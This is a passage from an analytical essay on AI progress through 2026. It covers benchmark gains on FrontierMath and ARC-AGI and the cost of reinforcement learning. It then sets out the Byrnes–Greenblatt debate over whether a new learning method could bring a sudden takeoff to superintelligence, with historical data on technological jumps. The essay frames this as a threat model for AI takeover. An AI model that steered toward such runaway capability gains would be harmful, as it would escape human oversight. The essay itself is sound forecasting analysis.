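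FrontierMath tests expert-level mathematical problem-solving. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes its 300 questions, which range from advanced undergraduate work to problems that challenge Fields Medal winners. In a contest at MIT, eight teams of strong students and specialists had four and a half hours to answer 23 of the questions, and OpenAI's small model o4-mini beat the average team. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records a rise in the best score from 2% to 40.7% over 2025, when the median forecast was 40%. In an October 2026 review of forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd put the best score at 94% by September.

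| Test | Early score | Intermediate score | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (all models, March 2026) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No score | About 30% (GPT-5.6 Sol, an estimate) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |
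| FrontierMath | 2% (start of 2025) | 40.7% (end of 2025) | 94% (September) |

OpenAI's launch figures compared Astra's adapted score with the standard score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the jump look like 8% to 99.9%. The estimate in the third row is that Sol would have scored roughly 30% under the same conditions as Astra. It comes from a co-author of OpenAI's post on the test settings, who was writing in kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News thread.

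Even the corrected jump overstates how much the models improved in general. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 166 points, Sol 162 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one scale. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had warned in August against treating success in one area as proof of general ability, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. The index scores support his warning here.

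Chollet's view changed as the scores rose. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) held that leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. A *Fast Company* article, excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes a description of the companies' method on ARC-AGI-2 as "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance. Chollet expected them to do the same with ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, at greater expense. When it took six months, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and would surprise a lot of people.

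ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not claim it was AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the world. Practice on thousands of similar games may also explain part of the result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the test games were new to the model, which had to find out how each one worked.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

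The most detailed argument that progress would slow came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In October 2025 he assumed that pretraining had stalled and asked whether reinforcement learning could drive progress instead. Reinforcement learning improves a language model's answers at a given length and teaches the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord found that most of the gain came from longer reasoning, which a company has to pay for every time somebody uses the model.

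He worked out exchange rates from charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Since that is about half the slope, the climb from 20% to 80% would take 100², or 10,000, times as much training. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, was worth a thousandfold increase in reasoning. Together these give:

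100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × reasoning ≈ 1,000² = 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

Scaling up reinforcement learning had so far added little to companies' total training compute because they started from almost nothing. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning already used as much compute as its pretraining in July 2025. Ord thought that one more jump might be possible without much more total compute, after which companies would have to rely mostly on longer reasoning.

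Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath show that the slowdown did not arrive in the following year. Longer reasoning does not account for all the gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at a simulated 40 minutes per task. The older Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. On the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none", and higher settings added at most about three points.

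Ord's exchange rates may still be right, because they describe the gains from more reinforcement learning when the method stays the same. Companies have since changed the method, the practice tasks and the underlying pretrained models. But if his figures hold, ordinary improvements in method would not have been enough. Redwood guessed in May 2025 that better algorithms were worth a 4.5-fold increase in compute each year, and at that rate a millionfold gain takes about nine years. Either reinforcement learning became efficient much faster than that, or pretraining could still produce larger gains than Ord assumed. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to both, and companies seldom publish the training curves that outsiders would need to separate the two contributions.

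### What the models still do badly

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked for failures on questions that most people find easy. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in surface details. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, these five succeeded on 86% of the groups on average.

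If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Many of these questions involve pictures, and visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

The exam makes the models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People who tried the original question in each group answered 90.8% correctly, below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test, so the size of any human advantage in consistency is unknown. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the finding about vision. Current models show consistent weaknesses on its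 2,876 questions, which ordinary people can reliably answer from an image.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not contradict this. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the models receive each frame of the game as text, so they can win without looking at a picture. These tests also don't involve a body. LeCun's example of the ten-year-old who can load a dishwasher on the first try is about household robotics, and rising mathematics scores are not evidence of progress there.

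Learning from few examples is harder to assess. Within a single game, Astra learns from less experience than most people need. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account what a system knew and practised beforehand, and language models have trained on far more text than any person could read. Sutskever's complaint that models need too much practice to become good at something therefore still holds, although that practice now prepares them for unfamiliar games as well as familiar exams.

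The ability to keep learning after release has changed least. In 2025, the AAAI panel listed the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a human-like memory for events among the main faults of AI systems. Today's models can save notes and consult them later, but a user's corrections do not ordinarily change the model's parameters. Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was preserved, which shows how much its performance depends on record-keeping. Frequent releases partly make up for the inability to learn, because developers can train into each version what the last one lacked, and OpenAI released four versions between July and November 2026. But neither saved notes nor new versions give a model what an employee learns from a year in one laboratory or firm.

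### What counts as the same paradigm

Some critics regard the recent results as support for their position. In 2025 Chollet distinguished scaling pretraining, which he thought had failed, from test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a problem when given it. On this view, reasoning models succeeded because they departed from the approach he had criticised. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model "extraordinarily" vindicating because it appeared to build symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models.

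Marcus was referring to the notes Astra wrote while playing. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", gives the order for moving two coloured mechanisms. This is a symbolic model in a reasonable sense of the term, but Astra wrote it as text, and OpenAI has not described any separate symbolic component that would have produced it. The episode supports Marcus's view of what good reasoning requires, but counts against the idea that language models cannot learn to reason that way.

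The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka concluded in September 2026 that Astra is "still a reasoning model", meaning a language model that learns by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and writes out intermediate steps. Astra learns to use a computer in the same way. The model receives a screenshot and chooses a click or a key press, other software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the reward depends on whether the task eventually succeeds.

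According to unconfirmed reports, Astra also has a looped design, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model of this kind, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 steps of computation without the memory that 44 separate layers would need. Raschka thinks Astra probably does something similar, but attributes its success mainly to better training methods and data. Looping changes how a network computes an answer without changing what it learns from.

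For the takeover question, it makes sense to define a successor to language models by its learning method. The reasons for expecting gradual progress, several competitors and human-like concepts depend on pretraining with human text, very large data centres and methods that the leading companies share. Adding reinforcement learning and tools changes none of these, though human text then plays a smaller part in shaping the model. A system that developers could build without human text would count as a successor.

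By this standard, the critics were right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough on their own. Sutskever's prediction of a return to research also looks right, since new methods seem to have contributed much of the progress. Those who thought language models would have to be replaced before a machine could handle unfamiliar puzzles were wrong about the puzzles. Under the looser usage, a model no longer counts as part of the paradigm once it succeeds, which would make the prediction of a stall impossible to refute. Defenders can make the opposite mistake by calling any OpenAI product a language model.

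### Whether a plateau could still come

The record through November 2026 shows a disappointing period for larger pretraining runs but no general plateau. It is less useful for predicting future progress, partly because models are nearing the maximum scores on the tests. A model that scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 can gain at most 4.2 points, so the test could not distinguish rapid progress from none. Epoch AI has released a harder set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the first benchmark run.

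The largest gains have also come on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is where reinforcement learning works best. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Companies may find ways to score such tasks, or progress may continue in mathematics and programming while it slows elsewhere. In the second case, language models could stall short of AGI even as their best results kept improving.

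Compute may also become a limit. In May 2025 Redwood expected growth in compute to slow by about 2029, as investment or chip production reached a ceiling. AI chips already used perhaps 15% of the relevant manufacturing capacity, so their share could double fewer than three times before reaching 100%. Redwood also expected slower growth in compute to take two or three years to slow AI progress. On those guesses, scarce compute would cause a plateau in about 2031 or 2032, unless better algorithms compensated.

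## The argument that a new method would make progress abrupt

If language models stop short of AGI, how quickly a replacement reaches superintelligence depends on how much work remains after its first impressive results. Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed case that very little would remain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), which he amended in July 2026, he expects a small group with modest hardware to go from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence in at most two years. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that the takeoff would be fast even without extra effort on AI research.

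The essay assumes without argument that language models will never do everything people can. Byrnes used to say that they would plateau. In a February 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he withdrew the word because chess engines have not plateaued either, though they only get better at chess. He also admitted that language models could do more than he would have guessed. His narrower claim is that they cannot keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years, because what they work out in use does not change their parameters. He thinks that millions of them sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, with no new data, would not develop science and technology, even though people did. Rising test scores do little to refute this claim, which is also very hard to test.

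### The brain as proof that a better method exists

People found companies and invent sciences, so some learning algorithm can do these things. Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and in his account it starts out nearly random and learns almost everything it knows. The instructions for building it must fit in about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Evolution had little time to add to the design after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Byrnes calls whatever explains this a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks language models lack it.

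These facts are better evidence that a more powerful method exists than that it is simple. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. Even a hundredth of that would be much longer than the program that trains a language model. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, says he thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model. He adds that even a simple core would not guarantee fast progress. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's systems.

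One objection is that if such a method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a very profitable technology for years after it becomes possible, though he names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. But he argues that the long search for a better learning algorithm does not show that the algorithm is complicated. He compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs take a great deal of work to find but look elegant afterward.

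### How little compute it might need

Byrnes expects that training a human-level system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22. He bases this on his understanding of what the brain computes, and he considers the cost curves of language models irrelevant to a different learning algorithm. One gaming graphics card would be enough, although training on it might take many months. He thinks researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and finish in a couple of weeks. This fits the compute estimate fairly well, since ten H100s at full speed, each doing about 10^15 operations a second, would need two million seconds, or 23 days.

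The estimate could easily be too low. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes can be right only if an artificial version needs far less storage. By another rough estimate, the learning in a human lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 operations, fifteen times his figure.

Even the higher estimate is small by the standards of the AI industry. A run of 10^26 operations, five times as large as GPT-4's, would pay for

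10^26 / (3 × 10^23) ≈ 330

runs of a human lifetime each. By Byrnes's own estimate it would pay for 5,000. This is the overhang that Yudkowsky had in mind, except that the hardware now fills data centres built for language models.

An overhang this large would speed up progress in two ways. Researchers could test hundreds of variations at full scale, whereas a language model developer can make only a few attempts at the largest size. Once a version worked, its developers could also make it bigger, run it faster or copy it without waiting for new chips. But they could do so only if it was already about as efficient as the brain, which Greenblatt disputes.

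### From unimpressive to superhuman

The most important step in the argument is about when a new method would become impressive. A language model is useful early because it copies what people write. Byrnes thinks imitation gives quick results but cannot go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would also learn from people, but in the way that people do. Someone who hears a remark she does not understand asks what it means instead of repeating it whenever a similar situation comes up. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language create their own, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

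A system that doesn't learn by imitating people has to acquire human abilities some other way. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes little more.

Language models can do a great deal, so a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do things they cannot. Byrnes expects such a method to stay obscure until very late in its development, like probabilistic programming today, which has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but is ignored by most people. He cannot think of any obstacle that would stop the method between that point and superintelligence but would not have stopped it earlier.

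Byrnes therefore guesses that getting from a method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 that assumes progress through language models, puts the figure in the millions. A team of fifty could do 30 person-years of research in about seven months, so Byrnes's estimate is low enough for the basement version of the old scenario. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years, with zero possible because a single training run might go from the first impressive results to superintelligence within a week.

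He sees many easy ways to improve on a brain once AI reaches human level. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learned. In the interview with Liron, he describes a million linked copies running at a hundred times human speed, which would do as much thinking in a year as 100 million people. The copies would not start out knowing everything, but if asked about cryptocurrency, for example, they might go from knowing nothing to understanding it better than any expert after a day of reading and experimenting.

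Self-improvement plays almost no part in this argument. In *AI 2027*, takeoff is fast because AI systems do more and more AI research, which outweighs the growing difficulty of each improvement. Byrnes thinks the ability that makes a system excellent at AI research will also make it excellent at everything else, so the critical stage will already be over by then. Further self-improvement would only shorten the end of an already short period. He told Liron that he expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job losses, because the new systems would barely be in use before they were superhuman.

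The claim about obstacles is the weakest part of this reasoning, because an obstacle can slow a method down without stopping it. The most likely obstacle is high cost. A new kind of system might do remarkable things on an enormous cluster of chips but still need years of refinement before anyone could afford to make it larger or run many copies.

### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt's central objection is that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. He expects researchers to first get an inefficient version of the new method working on a very large cluster. The resulting system would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Progress would look more continuous because this early system would already be valuable and other companies would be working on the same thing.

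Byrnes agrees that worse versions would come first but thinks they would be unimpressive and might come only 30 person-years earlier. Others in the discussion argued that the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that help individually, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful. One reply was that researchers might put the parts together in a different order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The comparison fits well if researchers reverse-engineer the brain, but less well if they find the method by trial and error, because they will then keep whatever works best at each stage.

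Greenblatt also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation or with language models. People imitate less than language models do, but he thinks a brain-like system would probably perform better if its developers modified it and added 10^26 operations of imitation on the best human data. It would then become useful earlier and at a lower level of capability, which would make the takeoff smoother.

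Byrnes thinks adding imitation to a new method would do harm. He compares it to a device in someone's head that made her repeat whatever she had heard in similar situations, which would interfere with her understanding. Predicting what a friend would say is helpful, but a person can do that without saying it herself. He expects any mixture that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model. His estimate of 30 person-years applies only after a method has overtaken language models. Greenblatt answers that developers need only find some way to use human data, and that people clearly do learn from one another.

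The evidence favours Greenblatt on this point. Starting with mathematicians' proofs did not limit AlphaProof to imitation. Researchers have already connected a language model to V-JEPA 2, and companies seeking a return on their investment would have good reason to try the same with a brain-like learner. However, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, became stronger than the original AlphaGo, which had started by imitating human players. Human data may therefore help a system become useful sooner without being necessary to reach the highest level of performance.

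Byrnes's main challenge to people who expect smooth progress is to name a bottleneck that would let a method show impressive results yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt answers that an early version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, although it would already be better than people at some tasks. On the estimate used above, that is 3 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, equal to the compute of about 330 lifetimes, would supply only a third of what was needed, and developers would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms.

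A thousandfold improvement in algorithms would take about four and a half years at the 4.5-fold yearly rate that Redwood guessed for language models. It would take a little over two years at the 20-fold yearly rate estimated in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which applies to reaching capability levels that other models have already reached.

Byrnes has given a reason to think the gap would close much faster. Neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he thinks that once somebody understood the outline, developers could quickly find the remaining tricks in those papers. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

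The other reason, which the July 2026 amendment refers to, comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Byrnes suspects that researchers who set out to do a particular thing in machine learning soon get close to the best possible efficiency. On this view, the long series of improvements to language models is partly an illusion, and the real gains come largely from better training data and from adapting software to ever larger clusters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give this view some support in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where the innovations they tested account for less than a tenfold gain, out of a supposed 22,000-fold. A reader of the first version of Byrnes's essay objected that he leaves out reinforcement learning, which lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it.

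Byrnes does not consider the comparison with language models strong evidence. He thinks a brain-like system would improve even faster, because it would not depend on curated data and cheap training would allow quick experiments. But Greenblatt doubts that early versions would be cheap to train, so the last point cannot settle their disagreement.

Even so, Greenblatt expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, which is not slow in the ordinary sense. He sees some chance of it lasting about a decade. He says this view depends little on language models reaching AGI. It rests partly on what they have shown about machine learning in general and partly on how other technologies have developed.

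### What Go suggests about crossing the human range

Greenblatt also tried to put numbers on the comparison with AlphaZero. He measures ability in standard deviations of the human distribution, so that someone two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations from 2.7 times as much compute:

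1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase

Greenblatt allows between 2 and 4, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. The strongest version used a larger network and a much longer run, and it seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels.

He puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median, the best human at 4.5 and strongly superhuman play at 7.5. A program that starts at the skilled level therefore has to gain 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s standard deviations, the compute has to grow by a factor of

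10^(5.5/s)

The table applies this to two starting points: a method that reaches the skilled level with a human lifetime's compute, and one that needs 1,000 times as much.

| Gain per tenfold (s) | What Greenblatt proposes it for | Factor needed | Final run, starting from 3 × 10^23 | Final run, starting from 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Go, high estimate | 24 | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^27 |
| 2 | Go, low estimate | 560 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^29 |
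| 1.2 | AI in general when it matches top professionals | 38,000 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^31 |

Greenblatt gives a factor of 30 to 300 for Go, a slightly narrower range than his values of s imply. He calls such a factor very small in some ways and not that small in others. A team that had been training on ten chips could easily get 240, and could get 5,600 with a large budget. For a factor of 38,000, it would need 380,000 chips, which only the richest companies could supply.

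The value of 1.2 comes from Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025). Effective compute counts a better algorithm as though it were extra hardware. GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much of it as GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams, ranging from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus. OpenAI's successive reasoning models improved by about the same amount on programming contests. The estimate has huge error bars, and it assumes that developers use part of each tenfold gain to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. If they used all of it to increase ability, s would be higher.

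A value based on brains would support Byrnes more strongly. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have about 12% more brain volume and score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Twenty such steps make a brain roughly ten times as large, which suggests a gain of 6 standard deviations. Redwood Research gets between 2 and 6, depending on how compute corresponds to brain size. At 6, a factor of only 8 would be enough to cover the whole distance. The estimate extrapolates from 12% differences in brain size to a 900% difference, and larger brains may be associated with good health or genes that raise IQ in other ways. Greenblatt nevertheless expects the returns for AI to move towards the brain's once AI is well beyond human level.

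The overhang of 330 is about two and a half tenfold increases in compute, enough to cross the human range if s, the gain per tenfold increase, were at least 2.2. A method as efficient as the brain could go from skilled to strongly superhuman on existing data centres if it improved as Go programs did, but would fall far short if s were 1.2. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much compute, even an s of 6 would not be enough without better algorithms. The efficiency of the first impressive version therefore matters at least as much as how steeply ability rises with compute.

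Go is also an unusually easy case. A program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, while a system learning to run a company has to wait to see how customers respond. Chess and Go programs as a whole also took many years to improve from weak human play to beyond the best humans. Byrnes replies that the older Go programs correspond to language models and AlphaGo to the new method. Greenblatt points out that, on this comparison, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. That scenario is much closer to what he expects than to a "brain in a box in a basement".

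### Older and newer arguments for continuity

Greenblatt's objections build on Christiano's 2018 case for gradual progress. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, Christiano's argument is that developers can use scale, speed and copying before AI reaches human level as well as after. On this view, developers with a mediocre learning method will use these advantages to make up for its faults, so the advantages will already be in use when a good method arrives. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this slow takeoff would be extraordinary by historical standards.

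Byrnes objects that this reasoning can apply to any one advantage but not to all of them, since something has to be holding progress back. His objection succeeds only if extra hardware cannot compensate for whatever is missing. If the early method is just inefficient, a thousand times as much hardware makes up for a thousandfold inefficiency, and the first useful systems appear early at great expense. But if current systems lack an essential idea, extra hardware may achieve very little until someone thinks of it, just as making a chess engine larger doesn't enable it to do anything except play chess.

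In a 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to a body and surroundings, and that most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions outside any one brain. He added that science had progressed at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists and their funding had grown exponentially. In his view, each discovery makes the next one harder, so a system that improves itself should find further improvements increasingly difficult.

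The argument about growing resistance applies mainly to self-improvement, which Byrnes's argument does not need. The argument about civilisation applies to him more directly, because a brilliant mind may achieve little alone. Byrnes would answer that people created civilisation without outside help, and that many copies of an AI could form their own society, starting with what people have already written. But civilisation took people thousands of years to build, and faster thinking would not have shortened all of that time. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built. Chollet's point is therefore more a reason to expect a delay between superhuman thinking and control of the physical world than a delay between ordinary and superhuman thinking.

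Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) contains a more recent argument for continuity, though he wrote it mainly to rebut the view that AGI is far off because it needs a new method. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years has a probability of t / (t + x) of lasting another x. Transformers had then been in use for nine years, so the rule gives even odds that an equally important advance arrives within nine more years and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. The rule is a very rough guide to timing and doesn't predict what happens after the advance.

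Alexander claims that new methods let scaling continue when scaling an old one stops producing results. If that happens to language models, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. Scaling would then continue "from wherever it left off", at the same rate as before. He also notes that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up. They have now done that, so a company willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

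The last observation works against his conclusion. Language models improved gradually partly because companies had to build each larger data centre before they could train the next model. A new method could go straight from small experiments to the largest data centres already built. If it were only slightly better than language models at that scale, progress would continue much as before, but if it used compute hundreds of times more efficiently, its first large training run would produce a jump in capability. Alexander gives no reason to expect the smaller improvement. Competition does make it somewhat more likely, because companies whose progress has stalled will adopt the first method that does better, even if only slightly.

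One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that a system able to keep learning after release would have to be trained that way from the start, and another thought it would need a different architecture. If either is right, companies could not add the new method to their best language model. A system trained from scratch might do badly for some time and then overtake language models quickly, which is closer to what Byrnes expects.

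### What each side has to assume

Byrnes's argument depends on a new method becoming impressive only when it is nearly finished. Low compute requirements would not be enough, because a crude version running on a large cluster would still give earlier warning. A simple core would not be enough either, since the transformer was simple too. The assumption is most plausible for a system that gains little from human data and cannot usefully be combined with a language model. That description fits Byrnes's brain-like AGI better than LeCun's and Chollet's designs, which can work with language models.

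Greenblatt's and Christiano's arguments hold only if an inefficient early version of a new method is worth running and extra hardware makes up for most of what it lacks. Language models fit this description well, but they had human text to imitate from the beginning. Alexander's argument depends on a stronger assumption, that the new method will overtake language models by a small margin and then improve at about the same rate. Chollet's argument holds only if a system's surroundings limit it before its thinking gives it a large advantage.

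A new method could use existing data centres, so a rapid takeoff is more plausible than it was with language models, which had to scale up from almost nothing. But Byrnes's shortest estimates also require the first impressive version to be efficient, to gain little from imitation and to need almost no further research. Greenblatt's range of six months to a few years doesn't require all three guesses to be right, so it is more likely.

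## What past technologies and algorithms show about sudden jumps

Greenblatt expects a gradual takeoff partly because of how other technologies have developed, while Byrnes finds some support for a sudden takeoff in the history of language models. Both are arguing by analogy, because nobody has yet built the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts used historical cases to study how often a technology leaps far ahead of its own trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to chess program ratings. The researchers looked for inventions with a revolutionary reputation and offered the public a bounty for suggestions. They then chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

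They expressed the size of a jump as the number of years by which it beat the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is

200 / 2 − 5 = 95 years

A jump of at least 100 years counts as large. It also counts as robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would have reached the new point.

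*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The chance of one in an average trend was about 0.1% a year.

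The 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that four of the 12, or 8% of all 50, would pass AI Impacts' tests. One commenter on the survey thought even 8% might be too high.

These percentages are more relevant to a successor to language models than the yearly rate is, because they better reflect the chance of a jump once an important new method has arrived. AI Impacts' sample consists largely of such arrivals. However, people suggested many of these inventions because they seemed to have caused a jump, so the sample still exaggerates the risk. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* put the default chance of a large jump at "quite low" and found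 the arguments for treating AGI as an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so.

Several of the ten jumps happened when something that had been improving gradually crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. By the time aeroplanes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record for crossing the ocean jumped by 351 years of progress. This pattern is the closest historical match to Byrnes's scenario of a method that improves in obscurity. But anyone who followed aviation could have foreseen the record, and Grace makes the same point about missiles.

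Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, which drew on newly discovered physics, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Counting small and doubtful jumps, the 16 trends in the data that measured one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Taking over the world would require many abilities at once, which makes it more like the trends with fewer jumps, unless a single general ability produces all the others, as Byrnes believes.

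Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network, was a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered only two years. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because AI can progress a lot in a few years. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a thousandfold gain equals 6.3 years of progress. AI Impacts would not count such a gain as even a moderate jump, yet it could take a new method from small experiments to the equivalent of the largest existing systems.

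Progress also tends to speed up after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, it counts against Alexander's assumption that progress would continue at the same rate after a new method.

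### A gain that grows with scale

The best-documented change of method in language modelling is the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which began in 2017. The usual recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can use all the earlier words directly. Both learn by predicting text, so this was a smaller change than replacing language models would be.

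A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible by using ablation, which means removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but a small transformer with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test raised the total to about 76, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

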